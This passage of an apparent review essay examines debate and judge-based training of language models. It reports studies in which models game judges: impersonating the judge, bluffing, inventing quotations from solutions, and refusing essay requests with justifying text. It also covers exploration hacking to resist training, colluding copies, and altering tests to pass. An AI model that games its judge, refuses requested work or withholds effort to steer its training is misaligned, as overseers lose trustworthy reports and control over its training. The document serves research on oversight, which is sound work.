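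This favours the explanation based on the judge's own ability, but Wang says that 12 pairings are too few to separate the explanations formally. More importantly, nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the model. The one smaller judge solved about as many questions as the model it judged. Kenton and colleagues used a judge weaker than the model in the no-opponent baseline of their debate experiment and, according to Wang, found that weakening it further sped up the hacking. But weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the model, so the result fits both explanations.

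### Requests with no answer key

For mathematics and programming, a developer can usually reward correct answers directly. For tasks like writing an essay, it is harder to avoid rewarding approval. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" in place of an answer key. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained three other models to get high scores from those judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

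When models were trained with judges that scored immediately, without reasoning first, their scores from those judges eventually came close to the maximum while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. The conventional test, which measures how well a judge agrees with the gold standard, would have given little warning. The 14-billion-parameter judge did slightly better on it than a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned, yet models trained with the smaller judge earned high gold-standard scores.

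In the hundred or so answers the researchers inspected from one of these models, it had declined the request and added text to make the refusal look justified. The gold standard still gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. In a separate creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, although the model had only 8 billion parameters.

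Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges had this effect only if they had learned from the gold standard's reasoning. The judges may have copied its blind spots along with its standards, in which case the gold standard could not serve as an independent check. The study had no human raters, but someone who asked for an essay would presumably notice that they hadn't received one. Training against a model judge can produce answers that would fool hardly anyone else, whereas the physicist's slick answer has to fool a person.

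### Does the model know that it is wrong?

A physicist who writes a convincing wrong answer usually knows that it is wrong, or at least that they didn't check it. These experiments measured what models wrote and what judges accepted, so they don't show whether a model recognised its mistakes.

The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment often couldn't have found the answer, because the training program had removed the part of the story that contained it. Zhou's case is less clear. The same underlying model could solve 93% of the questions when it worked through them, so it was able to find its mistakes. But it gave its answers in a format that discouraged working through the questions, so it may not have found those mistakes.

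Wen and colleagues also tested the programming model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from another model, whose developers had deliberately trained it to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than chance. That model may have had no internal record of deceiving anyone, or this probe may have been unable to find it.

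A model can also make statements without regard to whether they are true, which is neither lying nor honest error. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF makes models markedly more prone to it. A physicist can bluff in this way too, so indifference to truth does not by itself distinguish models from people.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model can produce misleading answers without planning to mislead. They multiplied how often a model already produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. If one kind makes up 2% of answers and the judge accepts 60% of them, it earns about 12 rewards per thousand answers. If another kind makes up 0.5% and the judge accepts 90% of them, it earns 4 or 5. Training should therefore reinforce the first kind sooner,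 even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer of the second kind.

This product correctly predicted which flaw training would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the flaw correctly in only 6. The researchers had planted the worthless answers in the model's earlier training because the model almost never produced them naturally (19 times in about 175,000 answers). Without the planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps, although the judge had the same weaknesses and the reward for exploiting them was just as high.

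A physicist can work out that a trick would succeed without having tried it, but the model in these runs had to find the trick by chance first. The runs show that reinforcement is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that models never plan it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and a far more capable one might reason about what its judge will accept.

Reinforcement can also discourage good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that models learn from a judge's consistent rejections of right answers, and that they can start refusing to answer when several judges share a doubt. A paid expert might also learn to avoid subjects that a client distrusts, which people wouldn't consider lying.

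### How well the prediction held

The physicist example predicted the direction of these results fairly well. In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, approval rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The runs that rewarded correct answers suggest that rewarding the judge's approval was often the cause. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with human raters, though the flaws in how they trained their models make the size of the effect uncertain.

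It was worse at predicting when a model would be corrupted. Zhou repeated the training five times with another model, Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. The model learned to fool the judge in three of the five runs. The reward rule was the same each time, so the incentive alone did not decide the outcome. A developer who sees no hacking in one run therefore can't conclude that the reward is safe.

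The human half of the comparison also rests mostly on argument, because none of the trials with people paid a lone expert for approval and then watched how the expert's answers changed. In the student consultancies, paying for approval would have favoured the truth, but those consultants had little chance to practise on one judge. A model gets thousands of attempts in training, so rewarding approval may favour honesty at first and stop doing so once the model has learned what the judge gets wrong.

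## Training models by debate

A model trained only on a judge's approval can find the judge's weaknesses and exploit them for the rest of training. Training by debate adds a critic that learns alongside the model. As wrong answers become more convincing, the critic has an incentive to get better at exposing them, so the judge should not have to spot every new misleading argument alone.

In the early training experiments by Anthropic and by Arnesen and colleagues, debaters were assigned sides, so the experiments could not show whether training by debate improves a model's own answers.

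### One model in two roles

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which the model chose its own answers. One model both solves a mathematics problem and critiques the solution, reasoning privately before it writes in each role. A weaker judge, which does not learn during the experiment, votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If the solver wins a share r of the votes, it receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r.

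The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The solver and critic were both a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver began slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not in training.

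To see what the critic changes, suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers below 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Of the 99 numbers, 49 are even and 19 are multiples of 5. Subtracting both removes the 9 multiples of 10 twice, so the right answer is 99 − 49 − 19 + 9 = 40. A solver that forgets to add the 9 back gets 31. It might also write the same wrong solution and add that the judge has already verified it. With invented votes, the rewards could look like this:

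| Solution | Votes without a critic | Solver's reward | Votes with a critic | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, with the bluff | 8 of 8 | 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Without a critic, the bluff earns the most, so training would make it more common. When a critic points out the double subtraction, the right solution earns 0.5 more than either wrong one. It earns less than before because the critic has found something to quibble about, but training would still make it more common, since RL favours attempts that score better than the model's other attempts.

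This differs from the invented $100 contest, in which both experts could choose what to argue and both did better by being honest. Here only the solver can gain by being right. The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues accept this because, after training, a developer would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and say that a critic that lies may still be doing its job.

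### What happened to reward and accuracy

Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded correct final answers directly, as a rough upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
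|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The researchers think it matters more that the accuracy lasted. A developer with no answer key would see only the reward, which keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, and would not know when to stop training.

They measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong solutions and *d* right ones, the coefficient is (ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)). It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. If the judge later accepts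 all 70 right solutions and 28 wrong ones, its approval rate rises from 75% to 98%, but the coefficient falls to 0.22. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed high for much longer with one.

The solver that trained without a critic did learn bluffs like the one in the example. It added comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way, nearly all did. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

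These tricks carry over easily to new problems. Rewards from the judge carried over from the training problems to new ones better than rewards for correct answers did, and the gap was larger when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a judge tends to make the same kinds of mistakes on every problem, while each problem may need different mathematics. A model could learn a trick from a few problems and use it on all the others.

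The solver that faced a critic did not impersonate anyone, though it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed. At first the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps the solver had actually skipped, and to quibble over wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. The critic won a few votes by quibbling, but seldom a majority.

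In one version, the critic's instructions were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. In another, they were to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both critics behaved the same way. This supports the view that a reward can shape a model's behavior whatever its instructions, as a fee shapes an expert's behavior whatever the client asks for.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only four runs with a critic, three without, and one that rewarded correct answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The later decline is easier to trust, since the solver learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried without a critic.

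### Did self-play settle down?

Irving and colleagues had hoped that self-play would find an honest equilibrium and stay there. The solver's win rate is not enough to tell whether play has settled, because it could also hold steady while both sides improve equally or cycle through the same strategies.

Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training and had solvers debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. If later solvers do better against the same critic, the solver is still learning. By this measure, solvers improved for about the first 40% of training, and critics for about the first 25%. After that neither changed consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. But they compared only copies from nearby stages, so the test might miss a slow cycle.

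To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the size of each adjustment to the model by three quarters. Half of each batch also went to training the critic, so the solver took longer to reach its peak performance. The two roles might interfere with each other because they share one set of weights, but separate models would need twice the memory.

Simpler ways of helping the judge did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, the solver learned to hack the judge even faster. When solutions had to be written in short numbered steps, performance peaked lower and then declined rapidly. In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws or used a critic that did not learn were no better than having no critic. Anthropic's 2023 design also let debates end undecided, so that the judge would not have to rule when neither side had made its case.

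### A weaker judge and a second turn for the solver

The judge in the main experiment could solve most of the problems itself, so it may not have needed much help. To test debate with a judge that needed help, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. They then compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from the solver.

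With each extra turn, the weakened judge stayed reliable for longer and the solver became more accurate, so both did best with a rebuttal. When the weakened judge read a rebuttal, the solver it trained was almost as accurate as one trained by the normal judge with only a critic. The normal judge gained nothing from rebuttals. Rebuttals also made almost no difference to judges' verdicts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but that experiment did not train the debaters, so no critic had learned to bluff.

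Here the critic did learn to bluff. When the solver could not reply, the critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold type or capitals. When allowed a rebuttal, the solver could expose this, but it also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic. Kenton and colleagues call the better results a tentative sign that extra turns help, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

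### Players told to mislead

A dishonest expert might want to deceive the client regardless of the fee. To imitate this, the researchers instructed the solver to give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with ordinary instructions.

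The solver also learned to disregard the instruction without a critic, so debate was only partly responsible. A judge alone gave right answers enough extra reward to outweigh the instruction. As before, debate's advantage came later in training. With the weakened judge and no critic, the solver spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard the instruction and then began to hack the judge.

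With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic made up arithmetic errors and bluffed. Training did not correct this behavior, because the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge became less reliable, but the solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary critics.

These results show that reward can override an instruction. This is reassuring if the model was told to lie, but less so if it was told to be honest. The results provide little evidence about a model that has learned to deceive without being told to. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned deception for later work.

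### Why the truth was hard to get across

For debate to work, an expert who knows the truth must be able to convince the judge of it. The researchers tested this in two runs that trained only the critic, with rewards based on the correct answers. In one run, the critic was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

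The model could therefore recognise many wrong solutions but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its first verdict, or that its votes may have varied too much for the critic to learn from them. The critic also had a harder task than an ordinary critic, because it had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

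Persuading the judge was harder because it had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was. A solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right number, so a critic who proved one step wrong had not settled the question, and the judge might then have to solve the whole problem. In the mathematical proofs about debate, the judge only has to check one disputed step. The experiment had only part of that advantage.

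### When the critic hacks the judge

All the successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed.

The collapse happens because a solver learns only from differences between the rewards for its solutions. If the critic can persuade the judge to reject everything, right and wrong solutions both get rewards close to zero, and the solver has nothing to learn from.

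The researchers conclude that debate training probably produces judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. This has the benefit of pushing the solver to be very clear, but it also makes the critic's win rate a poor measure of how many real mistakes it has found.

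A word limit is a crude remedy because it keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge with text but also from explaining a subtle error. In 2019, the OpenAI team found that a 250-character limit left debaters unable to say exactly what they meant. In the new experiment, the critic still became more aggressive and occasionally dominated under a 150-word limit, though the solver's accuracy held.

The researchers also had an answer key, so they could tell that the limited game worked and the unlimited one did not. Without an answer key, a developer would notice a critic that wins every debate, but would find it harder to notice a critic that wins slightly too often, or a limit that hides the most important objections.

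Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar, concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic on easier competition problems. The critic could write more in this experiment, with up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, per turn. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others.

The solver became more accurate in all these runs. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to say in its first turn that the solution seemed correct, then attack the solution in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

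The solver improved even though the judge got worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, explains that a solver can improve as long as the judge's signal is informative on average. Suppose a correct solution at first earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one earns 0.7. After the critic learns to pressure the judge into rejecting solutions, those rewards fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution earns 0.3 more than a wrong one, up from 0.2.

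So a hacked judge can still train a good solver for a while. We can't tell how long this would have lasted, since the published comparison used one random seed and fairly short runs. Wells and colleagues also put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic, which may have made debate look better. They regarded the results as early signs that debate training could work, and thought the judge hacking might be the more important finding.

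### Choosing among samples instead of training

Arcadia Alignment wanted a cheaper way to find out which part of a debate makes it effective. It imitated training without changing the models, by generating many samples and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That comes to more than 50,000 pieces of text and about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged every combination.

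Choosing the best of n samples makes high-ranking solutions more likely to be selected. In a pool of N solutions numbered from worst to best, the k-th is selected with probability (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers applied the same formula to critiques with the ranking reversed, so a stronger critic was more likely to choose the critiques that hurt the solution most. This let them strengthen the solver and the critic separately.

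The 28 questions came from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 (a set of grid puzzles), and formal proofs in Lean.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone raised approval but lowered accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge does not always lead to judge hacking. Adding a critic countered the hacking on the programming questions and the proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further with programs and puzzles but made the proofs worse. On the proofs, giving the solver more time to think helped more than debate.

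Making the critic stronger had almost no effect on the solver's accuracy. An ordinary critic told to attack the solution did about as well as one that chose its harshest critiques. This result may be compatible with that of Kenton and colleagues, whose critic helped only if it learned along with the solver, though the two seem to conflict. A solver that picks the best of ten samples has little chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks, whereas a solver in training has thousands of attempts. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a better critic might matter only once the solver has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

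A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over all the extra critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique helped noticeably only on programming questions with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for several opinions.

Strong critiques did help on some individual questions, usually by giving a specific input that made a program fail. On one programming question where even the best critic could not find such an input, choosing the harshest critique made the solver less accurate.

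An example that the researchers give as a success shows that a critique can win with a wrong calculation. The program had to calculate how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with a centre and two outer points, the program's formula gives 6 moves. The most effective critique gave the right number as 4, and the judge gave the program almost no chance of being correct. The right number is 5, because the walker's first move always reaches one outer point, and getting from there to the other takes 4 moves on average. The verdict on the program was therefore right, but the judge did not notice that the critique's calculation was wrong. A weaker critique contained the same result as the program, 6, and cited it as agreement with the program.

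The method has other limits. The critics had no private space to think, so they often listed several false errors before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Kenton and colleagues' critic could discard its false leads before writing anything. Selecting samples separately for each question also can't produce the most worrying kind of hacking in the DeepMind experiment, where a model learns a trick on one question and uses it on the next.

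### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

The theorem about prover–estimator debate does not establish whether training will find the best strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train the two players on questions from QuALITY. The prover broke a claim about a story into smaller claims, and the estimator gave each a probability. Stronger models made the final judgment on whether a claim was true.

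Training alternated between the players because, in the theory, the estimator responds to the prover's strategy. The estimator adjusted its probabilities after every round, using the Brier score against the stronger models' verdicts. The prover was updated with RL after every fifth round.

Neither player clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. The prover often broke claims into statements that had little to do with them.

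Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training optimises. They describe it as structural, not a result of using small models, but their evidence does not rule out that simpler explanation. Most of their analysis concerns a model with 1 billion parameters. In a run of 100 rounds, the prover received only 20 updates. They also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. They list small models, short debates and noisy rewards among their limitations.

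If the prover barely changed, the experiment could not show where its incentives would have led. It does show that a good equilibrium doesn't help if the model never gets near it. In practice, the method also needs an estimator that can assign sensible probabilities to claims in ordinary language, and these models couldn't do that even when given the story.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

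| Experiment | What changed the players | Task | Room for the critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, main runs | RL | Hard competition mathematics | 50–150 words | Accuracy rose and lasted |
| Kenton and colleagues, early runs | RL | Mathematics | No limit | The critic won almost everything and accuracy collapsed |
| Wells and colleagues | RL | Easier competition mathematics | Up to 768 tokens | Accuracy rose, but the judge rejected more right solutions |
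| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among samples | Programs, puzzles and proofs | One to three paragraphs | A critic usually helped, a stronger one hardly did |
| Guan and Hou | RL and supervised learning | Questions about stories | An estimator instead of a critic | Neither player clearly improved |

Kenton and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Wells and colleagues mainly to how difficult the problems were. The Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the easier problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues had to limit how long it could reason. A solver that is nearly always right also leaves the critic few real errors to find. If 95% of solutions are right, the critic can honestly object in one debate out of 20, and in the other 19 it can raise its reward only by misleading the judge. If 70% are right, it can honestly object in six out of 20.

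The models' ability matters in another way. In experiments without training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found gains only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers. Guan and Hou's players may have been too weak for any rule to work, while the DeepMind critic could learn to spot wrong solutions.

The restriction on the critic has the most direct evidence, because Kenton and colleagues saw debate training fail without a word limit and succeed with one. Task difficulty and model size varied only between teams, which also used different judges, prompts and training methods, so their importance is more of a guess. It would help to repeat the DeepMind experiment on easier problems, or the one by Wells and colleagues with 100-word critiques.

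### Has anyone used it on a released model?

As of October 2026, no developer appears to have said that it used debate to train a released model. Kenton and colleagues present their work as research towards future training, and Anthropic's 2023 runs were also research.

Mathematics was a convenient test, but Kenton and colleagues want to use debate for tasks such as writing, open-ended research, and making code easy to maintain as well as correct. Human judges can't keep up with training on some of these tasks, because a single attempt by a model working on its own may run to millions of tokens. The researchers expect current models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

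This will be hard to test, because an answer key alone can't show that a critic has improved an essay or a research plan. The researchers propose training small models with a small judge, then having a much stronger model that takes no part in the training assess the results. But an outside assessor can make systematic errors too, as in Liu and colleagues' study, where a large model gave high marks to refusals.

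## How a trained model differs from a paid expert

A fee gives a person a reason to act, while a reward in training changes which answers a model tends to produce. The claim that debate carries over from paid experts to trained models treats fees and training rewards as alike. It grew out of an earlier argument for having people play the part of models.

### The case for human stand-ins

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell made that argument in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Any method that trains models on human judgment can fail in two ways. Machine learning may not produce a model that does what the judges reward, or the judges may reward the wrong things. The second risk depends on how people reason and their biases, so only experiments with people can settle how serious it is. Some problems may appear only when people argue about realistic questions in ordinary language, which the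 models of 2019 could not do. Researchers who waited for better models would discover the judges' weaknesses late.

Irving and Askell therefore wanted people to stand in for the models until the models were good enough. Researchers in human–computer interaction use a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine, but participants in a debate trial would know that people were playing the models. The trial would be pure social science. Irving and Askell argued that at least some of what researchers learned about judges would stay true if developers later gave up debate for another method, because algorithms may change but people will not.

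They did not expect such trials to prove that a set of rules was safe. They thought trials could more realistically show that one set of rules reliably worked better than another, and that this kind of result was more likely to hold for advanced models. Developers can also choose and train their judges, and can avoid using models for questions that people judge badly. The main worry was that a trial would make a method look sound when it wasn't.

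This argument is mostly about the judge, and it requires only that the human debaters argue about as well as a model would. For the transfer claim to hold, they must also respond to a fee the way a model responds to a reward. The point about humans not changing applies only while humans are the judges, but Kenton and colleagues expect current models to judge the next generation.

### Deciding to be honest, or happening to be

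A physicist who learns that a new contract rewards honesty can start being honest immediately. A model in reinforcement learning can't respond to a reward it has never received, so honest answers become more common only if the model already gives some. The same is true of cheating. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, were rewarded for them and then used them more and more.

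Suppose a model debater makes a case of ten statements, and at the start of training each statement has an independent 60% chance of being truthful. The judge gives a reward of 1 to a case with no lies and 0 to any other. Only about 6 cases in 1,000 earn anything. If the model writes eight cases per question, about 95% of these batches earn no reward at all. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in one common training method, the model learns nothing from a batch in which every attempt earns the same reward. If each statement has only a 30% chance of being truthful, about 6 cases in a million are fully honest, and training may never get started. A judge who gave a tenth of a point for each true statement would avoid the problem.

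The OpenAI team saw this danger in telling judges to assume that one debater never lies. A commenter on the team's account was more hopeful, arguing that if both debaters lie and the judge rules against whoever is caught first, the more blatant liar will usually lose, so a debater gains by lying even a little less. The commenter added that this depends on how much judges care about trivial errors, because a debater caught in a lie will insist that the point is irrelevant. Developers can also start by training a model on examples of good debating, as Arnesen and colleagues did with transcripts of student debates.

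A rule that works immediately on people may be too strict to train a model. But a person can use a trick as soon as they think of it, while in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model did not exploit the judge's weaknesses when it almost never produced the tricks needed to do so.

### Questioning copies

A developer can copy a model partway through a debate and question the copies separately. People can't be copied, so trials with them need substitutes, and a determined liar could abuse the ones that the OpenAI team devised. In this respect, trials with people make debate look worse than it might be with models. Developers can also run the same debate many times and average the verdicts, so one unlucky slip need not make an honest debater lose. A client can't do that with two physicists because they would remember the earlier rounds.

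Copying could also make deception easier. Two copies of a model might arrive at the same lie without communicating, whereas two people would have to agree on it first. Debate gives the copies no reason to cooperate as long as each tries only to win. But Kenton and colleagues warn that models that already had other aims could easily collude to fool the judge, so the researchers want debate training to begin with models that are not yet misaligned enough to do this.

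### Whether one copy knows what the other knows

The proof about cross-examination assumes that the honest debater can predict how copies of the dishonest one will answer. The OpenAI team made this assumption because the two debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows.

A reader of the team's account saw no reason to believe this. If two copies of one person raced to solve different puzzles, each would spend their time on their own puzzle. Neither would know much about the other's, even if they could see both puzzles and follow each other's thoughts. A debater might likewise do best to think about its own case and neglect the details of its opponent's.

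Someone replied that the debaters were meant to share activations as well as weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are identical in every copy. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes while working on a particular question. If one model worked on the question and then argued each side in turn, both sides could use whatever it had worked out. The person who replied granted that this was uncertain, but considered it a smaller uncertainty than whether anything like debate would work at all.

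The solver and critic in Kenton and colleagues' training runs shared weights, but each reasoned privately, so the reader's objection applies to them. Such a critic still knows more about its opponent than a hired rival usually does, because two copies have had the same training, while two physicists may have read different papers. But copies also share mistakes. A physicist from another university might notice an error in an opponent's textbook, whereas two copies that learned the same error will not dispute it, and under the OpenAI team's rules, the judge accepts whatever both debaters agree on.

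### A few verdicts or a great many

Suppose one answer in 10,000 happens to contain a trick the client can't see through. An expert who answers 50 questions has about a 0.5% chance of using it by accident. A model that makes a million attempts in training will produce it about 100 times, and each success makes the next more likely.

Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. They tested whether a debate opponent could prevent it. The opponent helped, but only when they limited how much it could write.

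A simple model shows why a high score becomes less trustworthy as the search gets wider. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus the judge's error, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves around zero, with a variance of 1 for quality and 10 for error. An answer's expected quality is then 1/11 of its score, so an answer that scores 11 has, on average, a quality of 1 and an error of 10. In this example, a higher score still means slightly better quality on average. But if the judge makes the largest errors on strange answers that only a wide search turns up, the best-scoring answers may be worse than ordinary ones.

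In an online discussion of debate, one participant argued that human judges would eventually fail like this. People evolved to tell good arguments from bad ones when other people make them, so we shouldn't expect their judgment to stay reliable against a much more powerful search for persuasive arguments. Another participant pointed out that the individual steps of a mathematical proof don't get harder to check as the proof gets longer. Debate might work on other questions if the debaters could split their arguments into such steps, but it was hard to know whether they could.

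Honest debaters also benefit from a large number of verdicts. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out over the course of training, so that only systematic errors matter. A physicist who sees honest colleagues lose 45 debates out of 100 may decide that the truth isn't worth the extra work. Training can pick up that 55-to-45 advantage, even though it is too small to notice in any single debate. A rule can therefore work in training with a smaller advantage for honesty than people would need, but it has to leave far fewer mistakes to exploit.

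### Conscience, reputation and liability

The physicist has reasons to be honest that aren't in the contract. Many people dislike lying, and an expert who invents results may lose a job or face a lawsuit. When experts tell the truth in a trial of the payment rule, we may credit the rule for honesty that these other reasons caused.

Assigning one debater to lie doesn't solve the problem, because that debater may lie badly. Irving and Askell mention reluctance and lack of practice as causes, and these weaken only the dishonest side. Experts outside law, politics and philosophy may never have learned to build a consistent false story. A human liar's tone of voice, eye contact or pauses for thought may also reveal the lie.

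An early game at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. A judge had to decide whether a photograph that only the two debaters could see showed a cat or a dog. One debater told the truth and the other lied. They drew rectangles to show the judge where they claimed things were in the picture, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel, the only part of their case that couldn't be a lie. In informal play the honest debater won most of the time, by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could expose the liar.

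Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details in the picture as possible. An honest player can read them off the picture, but a human liar may struggle to invent so many that fast. Irving and Askell decided not to run a full version of the experiment without a more careful design. A language model, however, can write false details as quickly as true ones.

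Trials with people can also make debate look too weak. In another informal debate at OpenAI, on a question in theoretical computer science, the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next debate, judges could comment and ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater.

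Developers train models to be honest before any debate begins, so models may at first have something like a conscience. It may not last, since in Kenton and colleagues' experiment training overrode the instruction to put the truth first. A rule's success with people is therefore weaker evidence about models than it seems. Its failure is more informative, because if experts cheat despite having a conscience and a reputation to protect, a model with neither will probably cheat too.

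### Honest only for the reward

A client who gets true answers from the physicist doesn't need to know why the physicist is being honest, and she can keep paying by the same rule for as long as she needs answers. But developers often want a model to stay honest after training ends, when no opponent or judge is present.

Training by debate could make a model tend to tell the truth, to say whatever survives criticism, or to please one particular judge. All three earn the same reward when the judge is right, but they lead to different answers when the judge is wrong or absent. One commenter on the OpenAI team's account feared that debate would produce models that are good at convincing people, whether or not what they say is true, and that this would show only on questions where people had no other way to find the truth. Someone else was also quite worried, but thought that only a large number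 of real debates could settle the matter.

Kenton and colleagues make a more limited argument about how debate affects a model's character. Suppose a coding model discovers that it can pass its tests by altering them. If training rewards such tricks often enough, the model may come to act in general as if the end justified the means. An opponent that exposed the tricks would prevent those rewards. This is a reason to expect fewer bad habits, but it doesn't establish that the model would value honesty for its own sake.

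The physicist also wants money before the contract begins, but a model need not want reward, which is a number in a training program. A model that understood how training works could try to control what training does to it. One way is exploration hacking, which Jang and colleagues define as strategically altering one's exploration during RL to influence the outcome. In a debate, for example, a model might know a winning counterargument but never use it because it doesn't want people to discover it. The researchers found that models they had built to hold back could resist training, and that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back if they know enough about their situation.

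Developers would notice if a model stopped earning any reward, but they might not notice if it earned plenty with some arguments while avoiding the ones they hoped to encourage. An employee may also hide a skill to avoid extra work, but the employer can offer more money for it, which the employee wants. Increasing the reward has no effect on a model that never tries the arguments that would earn it.

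### Debaters better than any person

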